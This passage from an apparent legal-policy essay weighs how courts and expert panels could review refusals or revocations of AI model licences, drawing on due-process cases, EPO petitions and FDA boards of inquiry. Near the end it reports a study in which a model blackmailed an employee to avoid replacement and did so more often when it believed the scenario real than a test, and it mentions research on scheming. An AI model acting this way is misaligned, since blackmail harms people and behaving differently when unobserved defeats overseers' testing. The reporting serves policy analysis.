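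Without an emergency, the Court has been stricter. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), it struck down a Georgia law that suspended uninsured drivers' licenses after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible claims. The Court objected because the state refused to consider whether the driver might be at fault. An AI statute that automatically suspended a license after a serious incident would have the same defect if the developer could not first argue that its model had played no part.

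Recent cases about Chinese-owned phone companies show how little procedure a court may require when the government raises national security. In *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. FCC* (2023), the Federal Communications Commission had revoked a license after a hearing held entirely on paper. The D.C. Circuit rejected China Telecom's claims that it was entitled to see the agency's files, to have an opportunity to comply and to have a live hearing before someone neutral. Pacific Networks and ComNet, two carriers owned by the Chinese state, lost a similar challenge in the same court that year. In *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit also upheld a revocation, with one judge dissenting.

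Midpage's summary of the Pacific Networks case adds that the companies had sent the agency extensive written answers, some of them misleading or incomplete, and that the agency thought only revocation would work. A developer caught hiding test results would probably fare no better, because an agency that distrusts a licensee has little reason to rely on its promise to fix a problem. An honest developer with a bad test result should have a stronger claim to a chance to comply.

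### Secret evidence

Some of the evidence against a model will be secret. The leading American case on secret evidence is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, had bought several wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. CFIUS, a committee of officials that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, decided that the deal threatened national security and ordered construction to stop. The president then ordered Ralls to sell. *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014) reports that no federal court before *Ralls* had considered how due process applies to the committee's work.

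The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014) held that the president had deprived Ralls of property without due process. As Morgan Lewis quotes the opinion, the government had to inform Ralls of its action, give it "access to the unclassified evidence" and let it try to rebut that evidence, but did not have to disclose classified material. Mondaq reports that the trial court then ordered the administration to hand over the unclassified documents, which CFIUS had never had to do before. The judges did not reconsider whether Ralls's wind farms were dangerous.

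Under *Ralls*, a developer should see at least the unclassified test results before it loses a license. The ruling depended on Ralls already owning the projects, so it would help an applicant less. It might help most in a dispute over a license to hold weights. If the agency ordered Tarn to delete a finished model, it would destroy something Tarn owned, which is closer to forcing Ralls to sell its projects than to refusing permission for a future release.

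The main weakness is that the government decides what to classify. The executive order of June 2026 already allows it to classify the tests that determine which models undergo review. If an agency also classified the transcripts, Tarn's right to see the evidence would cover almost nothing. The phone company cases suggest a better practice. The Commission held classified surveillance evidence about China Telecom, but it maintained throughout that the unclassified record alone justified the revocation. An AI agency could often do the same by keeping its best test questions secret and basing the refusal on results it is willing to show.

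In Britain, when evidence must be kept secret from a party to a case, a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, can see it and argue for that party at a closed hearing. Parliament introduced the system for immigration cases in 1997 and extended it to civil cases in 2013. Once the advocate has seen the secret evidence, they need the court's permission to communicate with the client about the case. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects living under control orders must still learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions.

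A special advocate could easily ask why the agency had tested Tarn's model more harshly than a rival's, but would find it much harder to notice that a classified question about growing a virus had an innocent answer found in any textbook. Special advocates in Britain have long complained that they have no practical way to call their own experts. In an AI appeal, the advocate would need a biologist and an engineer who had security clearances and did not work for Tarn or its competitors.

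### Bazelon and Leventhal

Judges have argued for decades about whether they can review procedure without studying the science. David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit had their best-known exchange in *Ethyl*, the 1976 case about lead in gasoline. A three-judge panel first struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on lead, two to one, partly because the majority thought the agency had made "clear errors of judgment" about the medical data. The full court reversed that result, five to four. Bazelon and Leventhal both voted with the majority but wrote separate opinions, which Justia reproduces.

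Bazelon thought the panel's majority had shown that when courts evaluate studies themselves, judges with opposing views can each give a plausible account of which data deserve more weight, and neither account has much value. He called review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. He wanted courts to insist on a procedure that exposed the agency's reasoning to other scientists and the public, who could find mistakes that judges would miss. He thought courts could still reject an irrational decision, but should be more hesitant the less they understood.

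Leventhal replied that judges should show restraint, but that this was "abdication." He argued that Congress had granted agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them, and that a judge who had not tried to understand the evidence could not honestly certify that a decision was reasonable. He wanted judges to learn enough background to follow the argument, and to send a case back if a challenger raised a serious factual objection that the agency had not answered, but not to settle technical questions themselves.

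Judges Leventhal and Bazelon had already disagreed in a case about a refusal, the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). In 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency turned down every carmaker that had applied for an extra year to meet new emission standards, concluding that they had not shown that the necessary technology was unavailable. Leventhal, writing for the court, examined the agency's predictions about catalytic converters, found them doubtful and sent the case back. Bazelon agreed with the result but said he did not know enough to judge the statistics. He would have given the carmakers more opportunity to cross-examine witnesses.

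*Ethyl* itself is a difficult case for Bazelon's position, because the judges could not resolve even the procedural complaints without looking at the science. The companies objected that the agency had relied on studies it had not properly opened for comment. To answer them, the majority compared an early copy of a lead-exposure experiment with the published version and found the two identical. It also decided that several late studies, including one of children living near busy roads in Newark, merely supported a conclusion the agency could have reached without them. That finding required some judgment of how strong the other evidence was.

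Requiring the agency to give reasons causes a similar problem. Suppose Tarn complains about the scoring, and the agency replies in one sentence that it has considered the complaint and stands by the figure of 3%. Tarn had notice, saw the transcripts and got an answer. If the court accepts this, any agency can meet the fairness requirement with a template. To demand a better answer, the court has to know what a good one would contain, so it has to read at least a few of the transcripts.

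Leventhal seems to have been right about mistakes in measurement, since a judge can learn in an afternoon what it means to count a refusal as a success. Bazelon's warning is more persuasive when experts disagree about how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, because a judge who picks a side is mostly guessing.

### *Vermont Yankee*

The Supreme Court largely ended Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978). The case involved the nuclear waste assumptions that the Court later upheld in *Baltimore Gas*. The regulator had adopted them after a hearing at which opponents could speak but could not cross-examine its witnesses. Bazelon, writing for the D.C. Circuit, found this inadequate for such an important question. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It held that judges may enforce the procedures that Congress, the Constitution or the agency's own rules require, but that, except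 in extremely rare circumstances, they may not add others because they think those would improve the decision. In 1990, it applied the same principle to agencies' decisions in individual cases.

American law is therefore nearly the reverse of the proposal. Judges may examine whether an agency's reasons make sense, as Leventhal wanted, but they have little freedom to improve its procedure. If a licensing statute did not mention transcripts, a court could rule that Tarn should have received them only if it found that right in the Constitution or the Administrative Procedure Act. Under section 558(c) of that Act, an agency must hold a trial-type hearing on a license application only if another law requires one.

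A procedure-only court would enforce whatever procedure Congress had written, so if the statute required little, the court would have very little to check. A workable statute would need to give developers access to transcripts, a minimum time to respond and a written answer to each main objection, and to set a rule on evaluators' past employment.

### The European Patent Office

A version of the proposal has operated in Europe since 2007. The European Patent Office (EPO) examines patent applications for some forty countries, and appeals go to boards of technical specialists and lawyers. The boards' decisions are final, except that the losing party can petition an Enlarged Board of Appeal under Article 112a of the European Patent Convention. xepc.eu's *Article 112a Petition for review by the Enlarged Board of Appeal* lists the permitted grounds, which are that someone sat on the board who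 should not have, that the board fundamentally violated the right to be heard, that the proceedings had another fundamental procedural defect listed in the rules, or that a crime may have affected the decision. A petition cannot succeed solely on the ground that the board misunderstood the chemistry.

Only about one petition in twenty succeeds. The EPO's *Proceedings before the Enlarged Board of Appeal* counts ten successes in 197 published decisions up to the end of 2024. The *Annual Report of the Boards of Appeal 2025* (2026) reports two more among the 47 petitions settled in 2025. *R 16/23* (2026), a post on the blog Just Patent Law, lists 13 successes by March 2026, one more than the official figures imply, but the difference is too small to change the approximate rate.

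The challenges that succeed tend to involve plain procedural failures. In the earliest, a board revoked a patent because its owner had missed a deadline, but the EPO had never sent the letter setting that deadline. Just Patent Law's *R 11/23* (2026) describes a subtler case about a protective circuit. The opponent had objected that the patent did not explain what an "allowable" range of current was. The owner won that point but still lost the patent. It learned from the written decision that the board had relied on an objection nobody had raised with it, that the patent did not specify which components the circuit protected. Tarn would have a similar complaint if the agency refused its permit over biological weapons and an expert panel upheld the refusal because of a hacking risk that no one had mentioned.

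The Enlarged Board has stayed out of the science more successfully than the judges in *Ethyl*, mainly because it does not usually ask whether a defect changed the result. According to the EPO's summary, it refuses to consider whether the arguments a party never got to make had merit. In November 2025, it reopened a case in which a board, partly because of the boards' heavy workload, had denied an applicant a hearing. According to the EPO's abstract of the decision, case law allows a board to refuse a requested hearing only in a few specific situations, none of which applied, and the board could not weigh the applicant's right to speak against the need for speed. The Enlarged Board did not have to ask whether a hearing would have changed the result. An AI agency with a long queue would also be tempted to skip hearings, and a strict rule would remove that temptation.

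The Enlarged Board makes an exception if a decision has a second, independent reason. legaland.tech's *EPO's Board of Appeal* describes a case that Nokia lost even though a board had relied on a technical assumption without hearing the company on it. The board had also given a second reason, which Nokia's complaint did not affect. The Enlarged Board inferred from the words "also" and "moreover" in the original decision that the reasons were independent. It therefore did not have to analyze the phone technology, but this approach gives boards an incentive to add more reasons and join them with "moreover".

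Petitioners must normally have objected during the appeal, while the board could still correct the problem. Kilburn & Strode's *R 12/21* notes an exception for defects that a party could not have noticed in time, such as a reason that first appears in the written decision. The rule prevents parties from saving up a complaint in case they lose. A petition can also fail because the objection was too vague. Reddie & Grose's *Petitions for Review* (2022) describes the patent attorney firm's own failed petition about communication delays in a video hearing. The firm had complained at the end of the hearing, but the Enlarged Board ruled that the complaint was not clear enough for the board to act on.

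The process has been far too slow for AI. Just Patent Law's *R 0012/21* (2025) reported a successful petition four years after the March 2021 decision it challenged. A more recent petition took about nine months to reach a hearing and another four to produce a written decision, according to Just Patent Law (2026). The blog suggests that the old backlog may have attracted petitions, because a company could pay a modest fee and tell its managers for two more years that a patent's fate was still open. The EPO received 24 petitions in 2025, but after clearing most of the backlog, it had apparently received only two in 2026 by May 11.

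The EPO's experience supports limiting a court to procedure when there is a strong appeal body below it. The EPO's boards can reconsider the whole technical dispute before anyone files a petition, so two sets of specialists have already examined the patent owner's invention. If the agency made the only technical decision and judges reviewed only procedure, Tarn would have nobody to correct the scoring.

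### Remand

A court that finds the procedure unfair can cancel the decision and send the case back to the agency, leaving the technical judgment with the experts. For Tarn, the court might order the agency to replace the evaluator who had worked for a rival and have the new evaluator repeat that person's 400 attempts. If the new evaluator succeeded eight times, the total would fall from 30 successes in 1,000 attempts to 20, or 2%. The agency could then refuse the permit again without the court ever deciding whether 2% was too dangerous.

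Winning a remand often doesn't change the final result. Reddie & Grose found that only one of the nine successful petitions at the EPO up to October 2022 led to a different outcome. In that case, a board had refused an application as unclear without letting the applicant discuss clarity. Once the applicant had done so, the EPO granted the patent. In several of the others, the owner got a hearing and lost the patent again. The boards may have been right the first time, or reluctant to admit a mistake. The Enlarged Board can order new members to rehear a case, a sensible power for an AI court if the original experts have publicly committed themselves.

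Sometimes a remand changes the outcome. After *International Harvester*, the Environmental Protection Agency reconsidered and gave the carmakers their extra year, but set interim standards for them to meet. The judges had pointed out the weak predictions and left the agency to choose the new limits.

If a court cancels the refusal of Tarn's application, Tarn still has no permit, but canceling a revocation restores the old license, so a possibly dangerous model could return to the market because of a missing letter. American courts can avoid this by remanding a decision without canceling it. Under the usual test, which the D.C. Circuit set out in a 1993 case about nuclear license fees, they weigh how serious the defect is against how much disruption cancellation would cause.

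A remand without a deadline lets an agency win by delay, but too short a deadline can cause new procedural errors. After the Environmental Protection Agency had worked on its lead rules for nearly three years, judges gave it 30 days to finish them. Judge George MacKinnon, dissenting in *Ethyl*, blamed that order for the flaws the court was reviewing. Bazelon also thought it might explain why the agency's record of its own procedure was so poor. For AI, the deadline should depend on the defect. Specialists could rescore 30 transcripts in a few days, but designing a new test and hearing objections to it might take months.

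### When the first decision-maker is not independent

European human-rights law limits how far a country can narrow the court's role. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people and companies the right to an independent and impartial tribunal in disputes over their civil rights, which can include business licenses. In *Benthem v. the Netherlands* (1985), a garage owner had received a local license to sell liquefied petroleum gas. A health inspector appealed to the national government, which canceled the license. An independent body had heard the case and advised the government, but the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the government was free to ignore the advice.

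An official or agency that is not independent may make the first decision if a court with "full jurisdiction" can review it. The Court laid down this rule in the early 1980s in cases about the discipline of Belgian doctors. In specialized fields, the Court has accepted less than the full rehearing that the term suggests.

In *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), a planning inspector had upheld an order to demolish two buildings. The inspector was not independent, because a minister could take the case away at any time. An English court could not rehear the facts, but it could overturn findings that were irrational or unsupported by any evidence. The European Court of Human Rights found this review sufficient, because the inspector had held a careful hearing with many of the safeguards of a trial and the dispute involved specialist judgments about planning. In *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom*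 (2006), a woman had applied late for housing benefit, and a board that included members of the council responsible for paying it did not believe her excuse. The English courts could not decide for themselves whether she was telling the truth. This time the European Court found their review inadequate, because deciding that question took no special expertise.

If Tarn's case arose in a country bound by the Convention, and the agency's own staff heard the appeal, a court confined to procedure would probably not satisfy Article 6, because even the English court in *Bryan* could reject an irrational finding. That limited power should be enough for a dispute about whether an answer would help someone grow a pathogen. But if the dispute were about whether the evaluator had secretly kept shares in a rival, the court would probably need to hear the witnesses and decide the fact itself, as in *Tsfayo*.

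If the specialists who hear the appeal have fixed terms, take no instructions from the agency and follow a judicial procedure, they can count as the independent tribunal that Article 6 requires, even if none of them is a professional judge. The country could then limit the court above them to checking whether the procedure was fair.

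## Panels of technical experts without judges

If a court checks only procedure, the appeal body below it must be able to redo the technical work, and specialists are its obvious members. Three of them could read Tarn's 30 transcripts, decide which answers would help an attacker, and order new tests if the old ones were poor. They would not need anyone to explain error rates, which few of the state judges in the 2001 survey clearly understood. They could also rehear the whole dispute, because they would know about as much as the agency's staff.

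Companies and their critics have sometimes preferred scientists to judges. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a person entitled to a formal hearing before an administrative law judge (an agency's in-house judge) can ask for a Public Board of Inquiry instead. The board has three scientists, normally from outside the FDA. The agency has held two such hearings, on the sweetener aspartame in 1980 and the contraceptive Depo-Provera in 1983.

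eCFR's *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* (1979), still in force in July 2026, sets out the rules for the FDA's public boards of inquiry. The two sides nominate candidates, and the FDA Commissioner picks one member from each side's list and a chair from anywhere. Before the hearing, each side must hand over its relevant files, including those that hurt its case. The hearing is meant to be "a scientific inquiry rather than a legal trial". The rules of evidence do not apply, nobody may interrupt a presentation, and the board members ask most of the questions. Legal questions go to the FDA's Chief Counsel. The members vote and must give detailed reasons. Their decision becomes final unless a participant objects or the Commissioner takes up the case.

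### Aspartame

The FDA approved aspartame for dry foods in 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist who studied how amino acids affect the brain, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, objected and gave up their right to a formal hearing in return for a review by a board of technical experts. Doubts about the laboratory work of the manufacturer, G.D. Searle, then delayed the case for years while the FDA and a group of university pathologists audited 15 studies.

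GAO's *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a review by Congress's auditors, describes how the FDA chose the board. The agency's food bureau, the objectors and Searle each nominated five people, and the Acting Commissioner picked one from each list. Walle Nauta, a neuroanatomist from the bureau's list, chaired the board. Peter Lampert, a pathologist, came from the objectors' list, and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist, came from Searle's.

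The FDA asked the board whether aspartame might cause brain damage, whether it might cause brain tumors in rats and, in light of the answers, whether to allow it in food. The last question went beyond science, because answering it meant making the regulatory decision.

After a three-day hearing, the board rejected the claim about brain damage, and the Commissioner later agreed. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) calculates that an adult weighing 60 kilograms would have to take about 600 sweetener tablets at once to reach the danger level for a pregnant woman.

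The tumors were harder to interpret. In the main study, Searle had fed rats four different doses for two years.

| Group | Rats | Brain tumors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aspartame | 120 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Lowest dose | 80 | 4 | 5.0% |
| Second dose | 80 | 1 | 1.3% |
| Third dose | 80 | 5 | 6.3% |
| Highest dose | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

The board combined the two lower doses and the two higher ones, which gave tumor rates of about 3% and 4% and made tumors seem to increase with the dose. The four separate groups show no steady rise. Even if aspartame had no effect, the untreated rats would have had at most one of the 13 tumors about one time in eleven, so the evidence against aspartame was suggestive but weak. The board set aside a second study because 3.5% of the untreated rats in it had tumors, a rate the board called "bizarre". In October 1980, the board decided unanimously that Searle had not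 ruled out that aspartame causes brain tumors, and revoked the approval until someone did more tests.

Searle and the food bureau found mistakes in this decision. The board had written that two treated rats with tumors died at 8 and 16 weeks, which would have suggested unusually early cancer. They actually died at about 69 and 76 weeks. Another rat, which ate aspartame for only eight weeks, had a tumor that had probably started before birth. Combining the dose groups after seeing the results also made it easier to find a pattern by chance.

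In March 1981, the FDA formed a team of its scientists and a government lawyer to advise the Commissioner, a post Arthur Hull Hayes took up that spring. Three of the five members who examined the tumor question thought Searle had not proved its case. UPI (1987) reported that one of them, the statistician Satya Dubey, called the data "worrisome" in an internal memo. The team's statisticians calculated that a study of this size had only a 28% chance of detecting a five-point rise in the tumor rate. For a 90% chance, Searle would have needed 320 rats of each sex at each dose instead of 40. Two other advisers replied that the high doses, up to 300 or 400 times the acceptable daily intake for humans, made up for the small number of rats.

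Hayes approved aspartame in July 1981, after less than three months in office. He thought the tumor rate in the untreated rats was normal. The National Cancer Institute had found 2.2% in untreated rats of the same strain from the same supplier, and Searle's averaged about 2% across both studies. He therefore compared the treated rats with Searle's own untreated rats, left out the tumor that had probably started before birth, and concluded that neither study showed a danger. He also cited a new Japanese study as additional support, although the board had never seen it and the objectors had not had a proper chance to criticize it. Tarn would have good reason to complain if an agency head did the same to uphold a refusal.

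GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressured Hayes, but it did not evaluate the science. When its staff interviewed Nauta in 1986, he accepted that the board had been wrong about the rats' ages and saw no reason to withdraw the approval. He still thought the board had been right to ask for more proof. Another member thought Searle's rebuttal had answered the board's questions.

The board was independent enough that Searle's own nominee voted against the company. It was weaker on accuracy, and a second group with access to the data had to catch the error about the rats' ages. The law required Searle to show a "reasonable certainty" of safety in the minds of competent scientists, and competent scientists disagreed. Besides correcting mistakes, Hayes therefore had to decide how much disagreement the standard allowed, which is partly a question of acceptable risk.

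### Depo-Provera

Upjohn, a drug company, applied in 1967 to sell Depo-Provera, an injection that prevents pregnancy for three months. In 1978 the FDA proposed to refuse, partly because beagles given the drug had developed malignant breast tumors. Upjohn asked for a board, arguing that the issues were too technically complex for an ordinary hearing. Hayes appointed three doctors in September 1981. *Report of the Public Board of Inquiry on Depo-Provera* (Weisz, Ross and Stolley) explains that both sides accepted them because none had taken a position on the drug and together they covered the relevant fields.

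The board had to answer seven questions. Some were scientific, such as whether tumors in dogs and monkeys suggested a risk to women. Others were closer to policy, such as whether the benefits of general sale outweighed the risks and whether approval would encourage doctors to prescribe the drug for unapproved purposes. The board held a five-day hearing in January 1983, then asked six pathologists to re-examine slides from the monkeys and held a second hearing on their findings.

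The board advised against approval on October 26, 1984 (Multinational Monitor, *The Case Against Depo-Provera*, 1985). It concluded that the human studies were too poor to confirm or refute the cancer risk found in the animal studies.

Meanwhile, a British panel had also reviewed the drug at a public hearing. According to Hansard (1984), a health minister told Parliament that he understood the panel's evidence to include what the American board had considered. Britain had refused a license for long-term use in 1982 but granted one in 1984 for women who could not use other methods. Expert panels can thus give governments different advice on similar evidence, because they also have to decide how much doubt about a useful drug is acceptable.

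Upjohn withdrew its American application in September 1986, according to *Depo Provera*, an article on the controversy. It planned to reapply with World Health Organization data showing no increased risk of several cancers. The FDA approved the contraceptive in October 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3-Month Contraceptive Shot Approved by FDA* (1992). The board had delayed a drug that the FDA later considered acceptable, but the evidence that persuaded the agency did not exist when the board decided.

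### Why the FDA stopped using boards

The FDA does not seem to have convened a third board, most likely because of cost and delay. ACUS's *Hearing Procedures for the Resolution of Scientific Issues* (1985), a statement from the federal government's advisory body on agency procedure, reports complaints that the boards' opinions were not worth what they cost. In the Depo-Provera case, more than five years passed between the announcement of a board and its report, including more than two years before the board had any members. The case file filled 54 feet of shelves. The three doctors on the board had one research assistant, and one of the doctors was too ill to help write the report.

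A board also gave the FDA less control than an ordinary advisory committee did, because a committee offers outside expertise but doesn't make decisions. The Commissioner could still reverse a board's decision, as Hayes did on aspartame.

ACUS blamed much of the expense on poor management and thought other agencies should try similar panels. It recommended appointing the chair at the start, giving members more staff, separating scientific questions from policy, and letting the board talk directly with the agency's head when it submits its decision. The last change would have helped in the aspartame case, where FDA rules barred Hayes from private discussions with anyone involved in the board's hearing, so he could not ask Nauta where the rats' ages had come from. At a public meeting with both sides present, he could have asked without the unfairness of a private conversation.

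An AI panel could work much faster if it had permanent staff, members appointed in advance and a narrow question. Rescoring Tarn's transcripts should take days, but reviewing everything known about a model's risks could still take many months, by which time Tarn might no longer want to release the model.

### The science court

The idea that scientists should judge scientific disputes predates the FDA's boards. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist and engineer, proposed an "institution for scientific judgment" in 1967, which journalists later named the science court. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, recounts that Kantrowitz distrusted advisory committees because members often arrived with fixed opinions and answered to nobody. He wanted to separate scientific questions from moral and political ones, and to keep the people who argued a case from also judging it.

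A presidential task force worked out the details of a science court in 1976. As Physics Today described the plan, experts on opposing sides would argue before a panel of impartial scientists from neighboring fields. The experts would question each other, and the panel would then rule on disputed statements of fact. Elected officials would still decide what to do. For Tarn, a science court could rule on how many of the 30 answers would have helped an attacker, but not on whether 3% was too many.

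Critics called the plan naive and authoritarian. Their most serious objection was that facts and values are too entangled to separate. Choosing which facts to examine is often political, and an official-sounding verdict on those facts could decide the policy in practice. In the aspartame case, even the decision to compare treated rats with Searle's own untreated rats, rather than with rats in other studies, affected how much proof Searle had to provide.

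Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, replied that people can separate facts from values better if they try. He admitted that the decision to try is a value judgment. But if the same people state the facts and choose the policy, he argued, they will be tempted to bend the facts to make the policy look good. He also wanted scientists to say openly what they did not know, since a political compromise can hide a gap in knowledge that research might fill.

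His reply is fairly convincing about Tarn's case. A panel can count harmful answers without choosing the pass mark, though it first needs an agreed definition of "harmful". Separating these tasks is harder when experts have to predict how many criminals will misuse a model, because cautious and optimistic experts will make different assumptions where evidence is missing.

Nobody ever tested a full science court. Minnesota's governor tried to set one up in 1977 over the health and safety effects of a power line, but it never met. Political support in Washington had already weakened after the 1976 election. So the best evidence on how such a court might perform comes from the two FDA boards, though unlike the court Kantrowitz designed, they also gave policy advice.

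### How often the FDA departs from its advisers

The FDA now gets most of its outside advice from advisory committees, which vote on questions the agency puts to them. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1992 that the agency rarely overruled them. In a 2023 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues found that from 2010 to 2021 the FDA approved about 97% of the prescription drugs or new uses that committees supported, but followed only about two-thirds of committee votes against approval.

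An applicant who loses before a committee therefore still has a reasonable chance of approval, sometimes after submitting more data. The FDA may have had good reasons in many of those cases, because committees tend to see the difficult ones and some votes are close. But the pattern is worrying if an AI panel is meant to prevent false approvals. An agency head who treated the panel's advice in the same way would grant almost every license the panel supported and many that it opposed.

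The agency also influences the advice by choosing which cases to send and how to word the questions. The IBM Center for The Business of Government recommends doing both consistently, giving advisers enough time to deliberate, and thoroughly explaining any disagreement between the agency and its advisers. For AI appeals, the statute should give developers the right to a panel, so that an agency cannot avoid the panel in cases it expects to lose.

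### Who may overrule the panel

American constitutional law makes it hard to give an expert panel the last word inside the government. *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) concerned an administrative law judge who had fined an investment adviser, Raymond Lucia, and barred him from the industry. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission had chosen the judge. The Supreme Court held that the commission's administrative law judges were "officers" because they held continuing positions and had significant powers over hearings. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers. Lucia got a new hearing before a different judge.

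A permanent AI panel would probably fall under this rule. If the licensing agency were part of the Commerce Department, the Secretary of Commerce should appoint the members, even if a technical office chose the candidates. Scientists who serve on a single case, like those on the FDA's boards, might not hold a continuing office, but having the Secretary appoint them too would be an easy precaution.

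*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned Patent Office judges who could cancel a patent when no superior in the executive branch could review their decision. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only officers appointed by the president with the Senate's consent could have that much power. It therefore let the Patent Office's director review the judges' decisions. The FDA's boards already worked this way, because the Commissioner could reverse their decisions.

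As with the patent judges, Congress could not easily make the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security the final judge of license appeals, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without a Senate vote.

The official who reviews the panel will also be less independent than before. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed such limits on dismissal, and treated deciding cases inside an agency as an executive power that the president must control. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors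 because of its distinct history, an exception that a new AI agency could hardly claim.

These cases leave Congress with two unattractive options. It could have the president appoint the panel with the Senate's consent and make the panel's decisions final, but the president could then probably dismiss the members. Or it could have a department head appoint the members and review their decisions, but the president could dismiss the department head. *Slaughter* left open whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officers from dismissal, so protection for panel members might survive, but it would not stop a superior who complies with the president's wishes from reversing their decisions.

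Congress can still make a reversal awkward. It could require the panel to publish its decision first. An official who overruled the panel would then have to give written technical reasons within a fixed time, based only on evidence both sides had seen. The EU's court demanded something similar in *Pfizer*. An American judge could then compare the two explanations. If a commission ran the agency, Congress might also require more than a simple majority to reverse the panel. The Congressional Research Service lists supermajority voting among the options that remain after *Slaughter*, but warns that such rules could make agencies slow or unable to act.

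Jurs suggested a specialized federal court for complex science, outside the executive branch. Its judges would have the same protection as other federal judges, so the president could not remove them. But judges would again be deciding the cases, even if they knew more science than most judges.

### Finding experts on AI

The FDA could choose among thousands of pathologists and biochemists, most of whom had never worked for Searle. Far fewer people know how to draw out a frontier model's hidden abilities, and many of them learned it at companies they would have to judge. An appeal panel would also compete with the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers for experts. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects the verifiers to recruit former engineers from major AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from AI safety institutes.

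Kantrowitz's solution was to draw the panel from neighboring fields. A microbiologist can judge whether Tarn's model gave useful advice about growing a pathogen, and a statistician can check the sampling, without either having trained a language model. The panel would still need at least one member or adviser who knows how models behave. Outsiders also need time to learn, and they may miss mistakes that a specialist would notice at once, such as a test that made the model look safe because the testers gave it too few attempts.

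The experts' ties to developers are a harder problem. A former employee may own shares, hope to return or dislike a former boss. A bar like the 2024 model bill's three-year rule for senior officials would remove the most obvious conflicts, but it would also exclude the people with the most recent knowledge, and three years is a long time in this field. It could still admit some people with industry experience. Paul Christiano, for example, led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 and joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024.

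If both sides nominated members, as they did for aspartame, a panel could include people with known leanings. Tarn and the agency could each nominate five experts, and the chair could come from a neighboring field. The aspartame panel voted unanimously in 1980, but one case does not prove that nominees will be fair. If the other members split, the chair would effectively decide alone. Each side could also look for experts who had already taken its position in public. The FDA's rule against bias would exclude some of them, but in a field this small it might exclude most of the plausible candidates.

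Keeping technical staff in government is hard too. In 2025, the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 a year. That June, OpenAI's Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even if he exaggerated, an agency cannot match what the companies pay. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the AI Safety Institute, lost Christiano and Chris Fall in 2026. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorized $100 million a year for the center and let it pay technical experts more than the usual scale allows. The bill as introduced dropped both provisions.

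Restoring them would be a sensible start. Congress could also make panel members part-time, as the FDA did by treating its board members as temporary government employees. A professor may accept a few weeks of work a year at a modest rate. But part-time members keep their other jobs, which creates new conflicts of interest, and they would depend on permanent staff to run tests. If those staff came from the agency that refused the license, the panel would be relying on the agency's own people to check the agency's work. Separate testers would solve this, but the government would have to hire two sets of staff from a pool that is already too small.

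Even well-paid, independent experts would often disagree about what a test shows. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues put models in simulated companies where the models could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in 55% of cases when it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% when it stated that it was in a test. One expert could conclude that ordinary safety tests make models look much safer than they are, while another could doubt that a model's statements about its situation reveal what it would do outside the simulation.

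In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute urged caution about research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. They compared it with studies in the 1960s and 1970s that claimed to teach apes language. They thought both fields had used weak controls and relied too much on striking anecdotes and descriptions of behavior in human terms. The dispute over Fable 5 in 2026 was simpler, since a comparison with GPT-5.5 could have settled much of it.

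A panel can reduce such disagreements by having both sides agree on a test before anyone runs it. For Tarn, the two sides could choose the attacks, define what counts as a harmful answer and have two people score each transcript without knowing which side had supplied it. This would prevent the problem with the combined dose groups, because nobody could choose the analysis after seeing the results. Agreeing on a test might add several weeks, and a developer that knew the test in detail could train its model to pass. The panel could prevent this training by fixing the model version first and keeping the questions secret.

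Some doubt will remain after even the best available test. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make biological weapons, though it had not established that the model would. If a license depended on the answer, a panel would face the same difficulty as the aspartame board, and its vote could depend on which side had to prove its case. A statute that puts the burden on the developer would lead to fewer approvals of dangerous models but would keep some safe ones off the market, perhaps for years if nobody can design a better test. Putting the burden on the agency would let more safe models through, along with more dangerous ones. Congress should make that choice in the statute, because three specialists have no better claim than anyone else to decide which mistake the public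 should prefer.

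## Panels on which lawyers and technical experts both vote

Three specialists could rescore Tarn's transcripts, but they would have no special skill in deciding whether "training" includes generating synthetic text, or whether an evaluator's previous job invalidates a refusal. A mixed panel adds at least one lawyer, and every member votes on every question. An engineer therefore helps interpret the statute, and a lawyer helps decide whether an answer would be useful to someone growing a pathogen.

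Several tribunals of roughly this kind already hear technical disputes. They differ in whether lawyers or experts hold the majority and in how much of a case they may decide anew.

| | Members | Chair | What it may decide afresh | Time | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
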